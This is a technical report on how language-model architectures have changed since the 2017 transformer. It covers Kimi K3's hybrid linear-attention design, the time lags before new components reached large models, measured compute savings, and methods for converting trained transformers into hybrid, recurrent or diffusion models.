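| LongBench v2 (long documents) | 36.1 | 32.6 | 35.0 |
| Average of eight long-context scores | 52.2 | 51.2 | 54.5 |

Kimi Linear beat full attention on most of the tests, including short-context ones, so Zhang and colleagues call it the first hybrid to do so in a fair comparison. Most of the margins are about a point or two, and it lost on three of the eight long-context scores. Its lead on long texts also depended on how it tracks word order. Models usually encode each token's position in the attention layers, but Kimi Linear leaves this out and relies on its KDA layers. A version that kept the encoding averaged 51.8 on long texts, slightly below full attention.

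Moonshot also fitted scaling laws to five sizes of each design, with 0.65 to 1.7 billion active parameters. Kimi Linear's compute-equivalent gain over MLA was about 1.16, so it needed roughly 14% less compute to reach the same loss. Moonshot had tuned the settings for MLA and reused them for Kimi Linear, so the true gain may be somewhat larger. Even so, it is much smaller than the transformer's gain over the LSTM, which Gundlach and colleagues measured at 7.9 to 29 times in small experiments. Training efficiency is therefore a much weaker reason to switch from transformers to hybrids than it was to switch from LSTMs to transformers.

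### How K3 compares with closed models

K3's 2.5-fold gain in scaling efficiency over Kimi K2 comes from KDA and several other changes. *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works* describes this gain as the improvement in the model for a given amount of compute. K2 used softmax attention in every layer, according to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026). Besides KDA, K3 has sparser experts, new connections between layers and a modified optimiser. If KDA contributed the 1.16-fold gain that Moonshot measured in small models, the other changes account for a factor of about 2.2. Moonshot's launch post and the summary of its technical report give only the combined figure.

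K3 came out slightly behind the best closed models of the time. Artificial Analysis scored it at 57.1 on its Intelligence Index, fourth among 580 models, compared with 59.9 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 58.9 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The next open-weight model, GLM-5.2, scored 51.1. Kimi's own table shows a mixed picture:

| Test | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-LCR (reasoning over long documents) | 74.7 | 70.0 | 73.7 |
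| BrowseComp (finding facts on the web) | 91.2 | 88.0 | 90.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 88.3 | 88.0 | 88.8 |
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 67.5 | 70.0 | 73.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools | 43.5 | 53.3 | 44.5 |

K3's worst result against Claude is on a test of expert knowledge with short questions, where a recurrent memory should make little difference. It did best on the long-document test, so its 24 attention layers seem to be enough for recall at that length. That test is far shorter than a million tokens, though, and K3's report gives benchmark scores at a million tokens but no direct measurements of which tokens the attention layers attend to.

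Moonshot released K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3, in October 2026. In early December it led the open-weight models on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, according to Raschka's article *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, but it still trailed the best closed models. In mid-November Artificial Analysis had ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second overall. Anthropic and OpenAI haven't disclosed which layers their models use. Those models may be hybrids too, so these rankings can't show whether pure attention is better than a hybrid.

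### Distance from a frontier run

K3 has more parameters than any other open-weight model, but training compute depends on the number of active parameters. K2 trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, according to *Kimi K2* (2025). If K3 trained on the same number, the six-operations rule gives about 10^25 FLOP, a level that at least 33 models had passed by the middle of 2025. Even with five times as many tokens, K3 would have used only a tenth of the compute that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4. K3 was therefore probably outside the top ten by training compute when it came out.

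By the strict definition, no publicly known frontier run has used linear recurrence, so its lag is still growing. K3 came 73 months after the 2020 paper on linear attention and 31 months after Mamba. If a closed lab has already trained a hybrid at full scale, the real lag is shorter.

Purely recurrent models are much further behind. The largest training run for one was probably Falcon Mamba 7B, which the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi released in August 2024 after training it on 5.8 trillion tokens. That took about 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP, a two-thousandth of the Grok 4 figure. Hochreiter's group returned to the LSTM with xLSTM 7B in 2025. Some attention-free models have more parameters, but their developers made them by converting trained transformers. In Moonshot's small experiments, the only hybrid that did worse than a pure-attention model was the one with the fewest attention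 layers, which may explain why nobody has trained a larger recurrent model from scratch.

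## How much of the 2017 transformer has been replaced piece by piece?

Linear recurrence is only one difference between Kimi K3 and the 2017 transformer. Since 2018, labs have also changed the normalisation, activation function, position encoding, attention layers, optimizer and connections between layers, mostly one at a time. Each change is a graft, a new component put into an architecture that otherwise stays the same. Eleven of the main grafts took a median of 19 months to get from a first paper to a model on GPT-3's scale. Where researchers have measured components individually, each cut training compute by less than half.

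### Normalisation and the activation function

The first change was a removal. The 2017 model had an encoder to read the source sentence and a decoder to write the translation. GPT-1 kept only the decoder, and so do most large language models today. A decoder of this kind is a stack of blocks, each with an attention layer and a feed-forward layer. Each layer adds its output to the list of numbers it received, and the running total is called the residual path. In 2017 one block computed

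y = LayerNorm(x + Attention(x))
z = LayerNorm(y + FeedForward(y))

Normalising keeps the numbers in a range where training works well. Here it acts on the running total, so the error signal has to pass back through every normalisation in the stack. GPT-2 and most models since then normalise only the copy that a layer reads:

y = x + Attention(Norm(x))
z = y + FeedForward(Norm(y))

The total then runs from the first block to the last without interruption, which makes training deep models more stable. Shoeybi and colleagues made the same change when they got BERT to keep improving beyond 340 million parameters.

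Normalisation also changed, from LayerNorm to RMSNorm. LayerNorm subtracts the average of a token's numbers and divides by their standard deviation, so it turns (1, 7) into (−1, 1). RMSNorm only divides, by the square root of the average square. For (1, 7) that is 5, which gives (0.2, 1.4). RMSNorm does less arithmetic and works about as well.

The activation function is the non-linear function in the middle of the feed-forward layer. The 2017 model used max(0, a), and the GPT models used a smoothed version called GELU. SwiGLU, which Noam Shazeer published in 2020, adds a third table of parameters that acts as a gate:

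output = W₂ (swish(W₁x) ⊙ W₃x), where swish(a) = a × σ(a)

The layer can scale each number up or down depending on the token. Designers usually narrow the tables to keep the parameter count the same.

### Position and shared attention

Rotary encoding replaces the fixed pattern of position numbers from 2017. It groups the numbers in each query and key into pairs and rotates every pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. The attention score then depends on how far apart two tokens are. If the angle is 30° per position and a query and a key both start as (1, 0), their score when they are two positions apart is cos 60° = 0.5, whether the tokens are at positions 3 and 5 or 1,003 and 1,005.

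The changes to attention mostly save memory in the KV cache. The table shows what one layer would store there for each token if it had 96 heads of 128 numbers each, as K3's attention layers do.

| Design | Stored for each token | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-head attention (2017) | a key and a value for every head | 24,576 |
| Grouped-query attention, 8 heads to a group | a key and a value for every group | 3,072 |
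| Multi-query attention | one key and one value for all heads | 256 |
| Multi-head latent attention (MLA) | one compressed list | 512 |

MLA, from DeepSeek, works in three steps:

- One table of parameters shrinks the token's list h, which has 7,168 numbers in K3, to a list c of 512.
- The model stores only c.
- When a later token attends to this one, each head computes its own key and value from c, with k = W_K c and v = W_V c.

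In multi-query attention, all heads share the same keys, which lowers quality. MLA stores twice as many numbers but gives each head its own keys. The program doesn't need to write the keys out, because q · (W_K c) equals (W_Kᵀq) · c, so it can convert the query once and compare it directly with each stored list c. DeepSeek's version stores another 64 numbers for rotary encoding, which K3 doesn't use.

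### The optimizer

An optimizer is the rule that turns the error signal into a change to each parameter, so strictly it is part of the training method, not the architecture. Vaswani and colleagues used Adam, which divides each parameter's change by the recent size of its error signals. AdamW, from 2017, also shrinks the parameters slightly at each step, but doesn't apply the division to this shrinkage.

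Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues described in a blog post in December 2024, treats a whole table of parameters at once. An ordinary update changes the table strongly in a few directions and hardly at all in the others, so Muon rescales it to be about equally strong in all of them. Moonshot chose Muon for *Kimi K2* so that the model would learn more from each token, but training became unstable and Moonshot had to add a fix called QK-Clip. *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* (2026) describes side effects in expert layers. K3 uses a variant of Muon that updates each attention head independently.

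### The residual path

The largest models kept the 2017 residual path for longer than any other part. If v₀ is a token's starting list and vᵢ is the output of layer i, then layer l reads

h_l = v₀ + v₁ + … + v_{l−1}

Every earlier output has a weight of 1. The total grows with depth, so each new layer contributes a smaller share of it.

Hyper-connections, proposed at ByteDance in September 2024, keep several running totals side by side and let the model learn how to mix them between layers. Unrestricted mixing can amplify the signal. Growth of 1.3 times per step would make the numbers about seven million times larger after 60 steps. To prevent this, *mHC* (Xie et al., 2025), from DeepSeek, proposes mixing tables that contain no negative numbers and whose rows and columns each add up to 1. Two totals of 3 and 5 might become 3.4 and 4.6, but their sum stays at 8. DeepSeek V4 uses this version,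 according to Raschka.

Moonshot took a different approach. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Residuals*, replaced the fixed weights with learned ones:

h_l = Σ α_{i→l} vᵢ

Each layer has one learned query, and the normalised outputs of earlier layers serve as keys. Softmax turns the query-key scores into the weights α, which differ from token to token because the keys do. Keeping every earlier output would take too much memory, so K3 divides its layers into eight blocks, adds outputs normally inside each block, and applies attention only to the block totals.

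Chen and colleagues trained two 48-billion-parameter models on 1.4 trillion tokens each, one with ordinary addition and one with Attention Residuals. The Attention Residuals model made modest but consistent gains. Raschka notes in an explainer, also called *Attention Residuals*, that it did at least as well on every reported benchmark, and that it adds about 4% overhead in training and 2% in running the model.

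Other teams have already found weaknesses. *Delta Attention Residuals* (2026) reports that the largest weight in deep layers is only about 0.2, so those layers are only weakly selective among their sources. Attending to what each layer changed, instead of to accumulated totals, raised the largest weight to about 0.6. The naive method also triples the memory needed for saved results during training. The developers of *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* avoided this by recomputing some results instead of saving them.

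### Eleven lags

The table lists later changes to the transformer parts described above that were used in a published model trained with at least as much compute as GPT-3. Each lag ends at that model's release rather than at a frontier training run, because most recent models with published designs are below the frontier. Six of the starting dates come from Barnett, and the others are the dates of the first paper or blog post on each change.

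| Part | New component | First paper | First model on GPT-3's scale | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimizer | AdamW | November 2017 | GPT-3, May 2020 | 30 |
| Normalisation | Before each layer | September 2018 | GPT-3, May 2020 | 20 |
| Normalisation | RMSNorm | October 2019 | Gopher, December 2021 | 26 |
| Attention | Multi-query | November 2019 | PaLM, April 2022 | 29 |
| Activation | SwiGLU | February 2020 | PaLM, April 2022 | 26 |
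| Position | Rotary encoding | February 2021 | PaLM, April 2022 | 14 |
| Attention | Grouped-query | May 2023 | Llama 2 70B, July 2023 | 2 |
| Attention | MLA | May 2024 | DeepSeek-V2, May 2024 | 0 |
| Residual path | Hyper-connections | September 2024 | DeepSeek V4, April 2026 | 19 |
| Optimizer | Muon | December 2024 | Kimi K2, July 2025 | 7 |
| Residual path | Attention Residuals | March 2026 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 4 |

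The median time for a component to reach frontier-scale training is 19 months. The middle half of the times run from 4 to 26 months, and the full range is 0 to 30. The median is 26 months for the six components from before 2022 and 4 months for the five since then.

Some of that speed-up is real. DeepSeek and Moonshot invented MLA and Attention Residuals for their own models, so they didn't have to convince another lab to use them. But the speed-up also looks larger in the table than it was. No language model on GPT-3's scale existed before May 2020, so AdamW and normalising before each layer couldn't reach that scale sooner, although GPT-2 already normalised that way in February 2019. Three more rows end at PaLM, because Google rarely trained a model that large. At the other end of the table, a component from March 2026 can't yet have a lag of more than nine months, and if labs adopt another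 idea from 2026 in 2029, its long lag will appear only then.

The table also includes only components that large models have used. Researchers have published many activation functions and position encodings that no large model ever used, and those have no lag to measure. The median therefore covers only successful components, and isn't an estimate of how long a promising new component will take or how likely it is to succeed.

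The starting dates depend on what counts as the same idea. *Multi-Head Attention Residuals* (2026) lists several forerunners of Attention Residuals, including DenseFormer. That 2024 design gave each earlier block a learned weight but used the same weights for every token. Counting from DenseFormer would make the lag for Attention Residuals 29 months instead of 4. The rule also excludes GELU, which came out in 2016, a year before the transformer, and would have had the longest lag. Closed labs keep their designs secret, so these lags too are upper limits.

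### What each graft saves

Gundlach and colleagues, who found that the gap between LSTMs and transformers grows with scale, also tested individual components. They started from a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, changed one part at a time, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss.

| Change | Factor by which it cuts compute |
|---|---|
| Normalising before each layer instead of after | 1.87 |
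| AdamW instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Rotary instead of fixed position encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU instead of GELU | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm instead of LayerNorm | 1.09 |
| Different learning-rate schedules | under 1.05 |

The savings also overlap. Gundlach and colleagues built a 2017-style transformer by undoing four changes together: the activation function, the normalisation, the position encoding and the learning-rate schedule. Multiplying the separate savings predicts that the modern version should need 3.55 times less compute, but the measured factor was 1.33. Starting from an LSTM, the predicted factor was 21.7 and the measured factor was 7.9. Both predictions are too high by a factor of about 2.7, so nearly all the overlap is among the four small changes rather than between them and the switch from LSTM to transformer.

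Gundlach and colleagues suggest that removing a part from a modern design leaves the remaining parts badly matched, like a modern car with a Model T engine. This makes each component look more valuable on its own than it was when a lab first added it. The size of the effect is uncertain. Measuring from individual training curves instead of fitted ones gives a factor of 2.7 for the post-2017 changes, much closer to the prediction.

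These tests used tiny models and texts of 128 tokens, which may undervalue rotary encoding. Other teams' estimates for it range from 10% to 70%. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that many past improvements saved more at larger scale, which small tests would miss. As compute grew, however, the loss of the old and new transformers fell at almost the same rate, which is evidence against this for the four changes that Gundlach and colleagues undid. They did not test multi-query attention, MLA, Muon or the new residual paths. Multi-query attention and MLA mainly save memory, so a test that counts only training operations would miss most of their value.

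### Two other tallies

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes estimates that all improvements to the core learning method since 2018 total probably less than a factor of ten, or about 30% a year, excluding the transformer itself and the correct balance of parameters and data. Byrnes attributes a factor of 2 to 3 to expert layers, less than 1.5 to the components that Gundlach and colleagues tested, and perhaps another 2 to tricks they left out. Byrnes counts multi-query attention, grouped-query attention and MLA separately, as changes that made long texts practical, and gives no figure for them.

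This is far below what some people in the industry believe. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed in 2025 that algorithmic progress was about fourfold a year, which would come to about 16,000-fold over seven years. Byrnes suspects that Amodei's figure includes better data and engineering work that only keeps larger clusters running efficiently.

To check the tally, Byrnes used nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. It costs $73 to train, against about $43,000 for GPT-2. Byrnes splits this roughly 600-fold drop into factors of about 6 for cheaper hardware, 5 for better learning methods, 2.5 for faster code and 8 for better data. Byrnes chose these numbers to fit the drop, so they show only that the tally is compatible with it. The tally also relies heavily on Gundlach and colleagues, so it isn't independent support for them, and Byrnes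 has never trained a language model. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* similarly suggests that much of what people call algorithmic progress may be better data.

Barnett, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, catalogued 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and measured the resources that went into developing them. Only eight are architectural, including the transformer. The rest concern data, training methods, scaling laws, and ways to use chips efficiently or split a model across many of them.

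The experiments in the rotary encoding paper used about 10^20 FLOP, close to GPT-1's training compute. The RMSNorm experiments used 1.4 × 10^20 FLOP, the SwiGLU experiments 5.6 × 10^20, and the MLA experiments 1.6 × 10^23, half of GPT-3's training compute. Excluding nine innovations that needed almost no compute, the compute used per innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year. A ban on experiments that used more compute than GPT-2's training run would still have allowed about half of the 36 innovations.

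Barnett counts only the experiments reported in each paper, which leaves out failed attempts and later tests at scale. Developers also tend to cite their own work. For example, DeepSeek had invented five of the 17 innovations Barnett found in DeepSeek-V3. Even so, the low figures suggest that small teams can invent and test a component, and that proving it works in a large model is the expensive part.

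### Grafts against replacements

A replacement occurs when a new architecture takes over the entire role of an old one. Language models have had one, when the transformer replaced the LSTM in 2017 and 2018. In image recognition, vision transformers replaced convolutional networks, and in image generation, diffusion transformers replaced the U-Net.

Language models alone have had at least fourteen changes since 2017: the eleven in the table, expert layers, linear-recurrence layers, and gates on the output of attention. The count falls to eight if the two optimizers are left out and changes to the same part are counted as one.

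Counting the replacements overstates their importance, though. When Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to 2023 compute levels, the switch from LSTM to transformer accounted for 72% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. Correcting the balance of parameters and data accounted for most of the rest.

People often say that today's models are still GPT-2 in outline. The table compares four designs part by part.

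| Part | Transformer (2017) | GPT-2 (2019) | Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | Kimi K3 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | LayerNorm, after each layer | LayerNorm, before | RMSNorm, before | RMSNorm, before |
| Activation | max(0, a) | GELU | SwiGLU | SiTU, with a gate |
| Position encoding | fixed pattern | learned list | rotary | none |
| Mixing between tokens | attention | attention | grouped-query attention | 69 recurrent layers, 24 gated MLA layers |
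| Feed-forward layer | dense | dense | dense | 16 of 896 experts |
| Residual path | addition | addition | addition | attention over blocks |

In Llama 3.1, Meta changed most of the parts in GPT-2's design but kept their order and connections, so anyone who understands GPT-2's diagram can read Llama's.

### What remains in Kimi K3

K3 has kept no part exactly as it was in 2017, and only the choice and position of its normalisation match Llama's. According to Kimi, Moonshot uses a new activation function, SiTU (Sigmoid Tanh Unit), to control how large the values in the network get. K3's attention layers also have a gate that can reduce what a layer passes on. Gates of this sort are spreading. The *A.X K2 Technical Report*, for example, describes gates in both the attention and the normalisation.

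The overall structure of the 2017 transformer remains. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) examined K3's published weights and found a residual query before the attention step and another before the feed-forward step in each of the 93 layers. K3 is therefore still a stack of blocks that first mix information between tokens and then process each token separately, and it still generates one token at a time.

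K3 keeps GPT-2's order of steps, but two of its changes go beyond replacing parts and alter how information moves through the model. In GPT-2 every block can look up any earlier token exactly, but in K3 only the 24 blocks with attention layers can. Attention Residuals also let a K3 layer give more weight to some earlier blocks than to others, whereas a GPT-2 layer receives one sum of everything before it.

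K3 is not a replacement either, because it still depends on softmax attention. Moonshot kept the share of attention layers almost the same when it scaled Kimi Linear (7 of 27) up to K3 (24 of 93). Alibaba's much smaller Qwen3.8-27B has 16 attention layers out of 64, according to *Coordinated Mixed-Precision KV Cache Quantization for Efficient LLM-based Multi-agent Systems* (2026). *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) found a median share of one quarter across seven models from 2026. If attention were being phased out, its share should be falling as hybrids get larger, and so far it isn't.

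## Can a trained transformer be converted to a new architecture?

A lab can convert a trained transformer to a new architecture by replacing some of its layers and continuing to train it, instead of starting from random parameters. Amazon researchers turned transformers with up to 32 billion parameters into hybrids this way, using less than 0.5% of the tokens the originals had trained on, and the hybrids scored about a point lower on reasoning tests. But the conversions published so far that needed little compute all keep the transformer's feed-forward layers, and most of those that remove attention completely can hardly find a detail in a long text.

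Conversion could shorten the lag because part of it comes from caution, as when Meta kept Llama 3.1 dense. A lab can test a new design on a large model with a small fraction of the compute needed to train one from scratch, because the converted model keeps what the original learned. Since so little compute goes into the new design, a conversion wouldn't count as a frontier run, and the usual way of measuring the lag would miss it.

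### Weights and outputs

Upcycling starts the new model from the old model's weights (its trained parameters), so the two models need parts of matching shape. Distillation trains the new model (the student) to imitate the outputs of the old one (the teacher), so the models only need to share a token vocabulary. Most projects combine both methods.

In distillation the usual loss at each position is

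Σ p(w) × log(p(w) / q(w))

summed over every token w in the vocabulary, where p is the teacher's probability and q is the student's. If the teacher gives 0.7 to "cat" and 0.3 to "dog" while the student gives 0.5 to each, the loss is about 0.08. It reaches zero only when the two agree. Ordinary training uses only the word that actually came next, whereas the teacher's probabilities also show how plausible the other words were, so the student learns more from each token.

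### Copying a feed-forward layer into experts

Komatsuzaki, Lee-Thorp and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse Upcycling*, turned dense transformers into MoE models as follows:

- Replace half of the feed-forward layers with MoE layers.
- Start each of the 32 experts in a new layer as an exact copy of the feed-forward layer it replaces.
- Give each new layer a router with random parameters.
- Copy everything else unchanged, and continue training with the old settings.

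A random router does little harm at first because the experts are identical. If it gives weights of 0.73 and 0.27 to two experts that both output 10, the result is still 10. Quality still dipped at the start in these experiments, and the dip was larger with more experts. One likely reason is that most of the routers let each expert choose its tokens, so some tokens went to several experts and others to none.

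Converting a dense model to an MoE model saved a lot of training for a lab that already had the dense model. Raising a mid-sized vision transformer's accuracy by one point, on a test with ten labelled pictures per class, took 58% more training time if the model stayed dense and 13% more if it was converted. Two T5 language models scored 1.5 to 2 points higher on SuperGLUE than their dense counterparts after conversion and about 50% more training. An MoE model trained from scratch on text needed about 120% of the dense model's training compute to match the converted model.

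### When training from scratch wins

Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues (2024), in *OLMoE*, got a much less favourable result. They upcycled a dense model with about a billion parameters that had trained on 2 trillion tokens, then trained the resulting MoE model on another 610 billion. An MoE model trained from scratch caught up after about 500 billion tokens, a quarter of the dense model's training tokens. They suspected that the copied parameters were already so well suited to a dense model that they left little room for exploration during further training. Upcycling also ties the new model to choices made for the old one, such as how its parameters were initialized, so they trained OLMoE itself from scratch.

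Liew, Kato and Takase (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Upcycling Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, found a formula that helps to explain why the two results differ. They trained dense models of 15 million to a billion parameters for various numbers of tokens D₁, upcycled them, and trained them for another D₂ tokens. For a model of fixed size, the loss followed

L = A × D₁^(−α₁) × D₂^(−α₂ + α₃ log D₁) + E

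where the other letters are fitted constants. More dense training (a larger D₁) lowers the loss the new model starts from, but it also makes the exponent on D₂ weaker, so each further token helps less. Liew and colleagues' explanation is that copies of a well-trained layer are slow to become different from one another.

They then estimated how many training tokens it takes before an MoE model trained from scratch uses its data more efficiently than an upcycled one. With eight experts, two of them active, that threshold was about 4 billion tokens for a dense model with a billion parameters, and it fell as the dense model grew. Large models train on trillions of tokens, so the formula implies that upcycling is inefficient at frontier scale. This extrapolates far beyond the experiments, which stopped at a few hundred billion tokens, but it agrees with what labs did. Alibaba used upcycling for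 a Qwen2 model and Mistral reportedly did for Mixtral, while DeepSeek trained the much larger DeepSeek-V3 from scratch.

### Replacing attention with recurrence

Converting a transformer to a recurrent architecture is harder because a transformer has no direct counterpart to a recurrent layer. But many linear-recurrence layers also use queries, keys and values, so they can start from copies of the attention layer's weights.

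Bick, Li and colleagues converted Microsoft's Phi-1.5, which has 1.3 billion parameters, into a form of Mamba-2 using 3 billion training tokens (*Transformers to SSMs*, 2024). They first trained each new layer to reproduce the weights that the old attention layer gave to earlier tokens, then each block to match the old block's output, and finally the whole model to match the old model's predictions. Bick's group later applied a similar method to Meta's Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. *Llamba* (2025) explains that the new model had to keep the original's overall architecture and change little besides the attention layers.

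Other teams kept the general approach but varied the budget:

- RADLADS (2025) produced purely recurrent versions of Qwen models with up to 72 billion parameters, using at most 700 million tokens each.
- Manifest AI, a start-up, replaced all the attention in Qwen3 14B with its own recurrent layer to make Brumby-14B. Training took 60 hours on 32 H100 chips and cost about $4,000, not counting what Alibaba had spent on Qwen3.
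- Nvidia's Jet-Nemotron kept two full-attention layers out of 28 and trained for about 400 billion more tokens. It scored higher than its source model on most tests, though some of the gain probably came from the new data.

The table compares several converted models with their source transformers. For Priming, Amazon's method, the source score comes from a transformer that received the same extra training as the converted model. Each maths figure is the average of eight scores on school and competition problems.

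| Converted model | Source | Attention layers kept | Added training | Test | Source score | Converted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-Mamba | Phi-1.5 | none | 3 billion tokens | ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 48.0 | 44.1 |
| Llamba-3B | Llama 3.2 3B | none | under 0.1% of a normal run | Maths | 30.5 | 14.3 |
| QRWKV6-7B (RADLADS) | Qwen2.5 7B | none | at most 0.7 billion tokens | Maths | 49.0 | 10.6 |
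| Brumby-14B | Qwen3 14B | none | about $4,000 | MMLU-Pro | 55 | 36 |
| Jet-Nemotron-2B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 2 of 28 | about 400 billion tokens | MMLU-Pro | 29 | 39 |
| Priming 8B | Qwen3 8B | half | under 150 billion tokens | Eight reasoning tests | 57.4 | 56.8 |
| OPAL | Qwen3 4B | a quarter | 3 billion tokens | Maths | 81.1 | 67.6 |

The maths figures come from *On-Policy Attention Linearization* (Raje, Nayak and colleagues, 2026), which also tested whether the models could retrieve items hidden in texts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. The transformers from which Llamba-3B and QRWKV6-7B were converted retrieved at least 94% of the items, while the converted models retrieved fewer than 1%. Zebra-Llama-8B, another converted model, keeps some attention and retrieved 68%. Raje and colleagues ran these tests to show that their own method, OPAL, was better, but the gaps are too wide to be explained by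 bias.

Scores on multiple-choice tests can hide failures like this because guessing earns marks. *Untangling Component Imbalance in Hybrid Linear Attention Conversion Methods* (2025) reports that Llama 3 8B, converted to linear attention with brief fine-tuning, kept about 50% of its original score on six tests. The same model with its attention removed kept 48%. Mistral 7B kept 74% after conversion and 50% with its attention removed.

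### Training on the student's own mistakes

Raje and colleagues blame much of the loss on the text used for distillation. The student usually reads passages from a fixed collection, so its memory always holds a correct history. When it generates its own text, an early mistake enters the memory and affects every later word, which did not happen in training. Some converted models repeat themselves or drift into unrelated text.

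OPAL adds a stage in which the student writes its own continuations and the teacher scores every token. The passages start at 512 tokens and double in length, up to 32,000, whenever progress stalls. Two thirds of the 3 billion training tokens come from this stage. The converted Qwen3 4B found every hidden item in nearly all the retrieval tests and kept 83% of the original's average maths score. A converted 7-billion-parameter model from Xiaomi kept 93%.

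A controlled comparison supports this explanation. After 400 million tokens of training, the Qwen3 hybrid solved 33.3% of the problems from a 2024 mathematics competition when trained on its own text, 17.1% when trained on fixed text, and 17.5% when trained on text the teacher had written. But with OPAL, the Qwen3 hybrid kept only 87% of its source's score on common-sense questions. A later method, *On-Policy Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026), also uses the student's own text to choose which attention layers to keep, and needs about 2.3 billion tokens in total.

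### Priming

Chattopadhyay, Nunez and colleagues (2026) asked in *Priming* which attention layers a recurrent layer can imitate. The answer depends on how much information has to pass from the earlier part of a text to the later part. If three later words all weigh three earlier words in the same proportions, say 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the memory only needs to store one weighted average, but if each later word looks up a different earlier word, it has to store all three separately. The Hankel rank, from control theory, measures exactly how much memory is needed, and a recurrent layer can reproduce an attention layer exactly on a given text only if its memory is at least that large.

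Calculating the rank for every layer and text isn't practical, so the team used a cheaper test. They limited one attention layer at a time to the most recent 2,048 tokens and measured how much the model's scores on long texts fell. Then they kept the half of the layers that mattered most and replaced the rest, as follows:

- Copy the query, key, value and output tables from each old attention layer into the new recurrent one.
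- Train the new layers so that the hybrid reproduces the transformer's internal outputs on web text.
- Train the whole model on the tasks it is meant for.

The choice of which layers to keep made a big difference. In Qwen3 8B, the important layers were in the middle of the network, and the early ones hardly mattered. On texts of 128,000 tokens, hybrids that kept the important layers reached 82% of a transformer's score, while hybrids that kept evenly spaced layers reached 52%.

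The 32-billion-parameter hybrid averaged 63.0 on eight reasoning tests, compared with 59.2 for the Qwen3 32B it came from and 64.1 for a plain Qwen3 32B given the same extra training. Changing the architecture therefore lowered the score by about a point. The hybrid wrote up to 2.1 times as fast on long texts. It was slower on short ones, taking 32% longer to produce its first word after a 16,000-token prompt, partly because programmers have put far more effort into making attention fast.

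In Amazon's October post on the method, *Can we change an AI model's architecture without retraining it from scratch?*, Zancato (2026) reported that conversion took less than 1% as much training as the original run. The percentage is small partly because the original run was so long. Qwen3 8B trained on 36 trillion tokens, and the conversion used up to 150 billion. DeepMind's Chinchilla trained on 20 tokens per parameter, which would be 160 billion tokens for an 8-billion-parameter model. By that standard, the added training was about as long as a full run, which makes it less surprising that the hybrid could adjust.

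### Conversions at larger scale

Priming's developers haven't tested it on models above 32 billion parameters. Some Chinese developers have converted larger models, with much more added training. *MiniCPM-SALA* (2026) started from a transformer that was partway through training, at 7 trillion tokens, and converted it to a hybrid with about 2 trillion more. Ant Group converted a model with 6.1 billion active parameters using an additional trillion tokens, according to the model card for *Ring-flash-linear-2.0*.

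The largest published case is Ant Group's trillion-parameter Ling 2.5, a hybrid released in early 2026. According to *Ring-2.5-1T*, the Hugging Face model card for its reasoning version, the company changed the attention layers of the earlier Ling 2.0 "through incremental training". Seven in eight layers became linear attention, and the rest became MLA. On outputs longer than 32,000 tokens, the new model generates text more than three times as fast as the old one.

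Ant Group expanded the training text from 20 to 29 trillion tokens, and active parameters rose from 51 to 63 billion, according to SGLang's *Ling 2.5 1T*. If all 9 trillion extra tokens came after the change, the six-operations rule gives 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP for that stage, more than half of the 6.1 × 10^24 used for the original. That makes the conversion a second large training run, though the extra text would have improved an unchanged model too. The company seems satisfied with the approach, since *Ling and Ring 2.6 Technical Report* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes upgrading the same base model again "instead of training from scratch". The two stages together come to just under 10^25 FLOP, well below a frontier run.

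Converting late also makes sense because recurrent layers hardly speed up training on short texts. *Every Attention Matters* (2025), Ant Group's report on its earlier hybrids, reports that linear attention saves little until texts reach about 8,000 tokens. A lab can therefore do most of its training with ordinary attention, whose software is mature, and switch when it starts training on long texts.

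### From language model to diffusion model

Turning an ordinary language model into a text diffusion model is simpler because the architecture can stay the same and all the existing weights still fit. The developer only has to let attention reach later positions and train the model to predict masked tokens.

In 2025, Jiacheng Ye and colleagues at the University of Hong Kong and Huawei released Dream 7B, a well-measured example of such a conversion. They started from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B and trained it on another 580 billion tokens, about 3% of the 18 trillion used to train Qwen2.5. Dream scored 69.5 on MMLU, 2.4 points below Qwen2.5, and 57.9 on HumanEval, 1.2 points above it. LLaDA, which was trained from scratch on four times as many tokens, scored lower than Dream on both, by more than 22 points on HumanEval. Dream solved 81% of small sudoku puzzles, compared with 21% for Qwen2.5, probably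 because a solver needs to use cells that come later in the grid. Ye and colleagues found that they had to keep the learning rate low, because larger steps quickly erased what the model had learned from left-to-right training.

Dream is also good evidence that conversion can make a design practical even if training it from scratch takes a lot of compute. A lab could limit text diffusion's 16-fold increase in compute to the last few percent of training.

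### How different can the new design be?

All the low-compute conversions from attention to recurrence kept the feed-forward layers, which hold nearly four fifths of the parameters in each block of Qwen3 8B. Priming replaced half of the attention layers, so it changed only about a tenth of the parameters in the blocks, and most of the new layers' weight matrices started as copies of existing ones.

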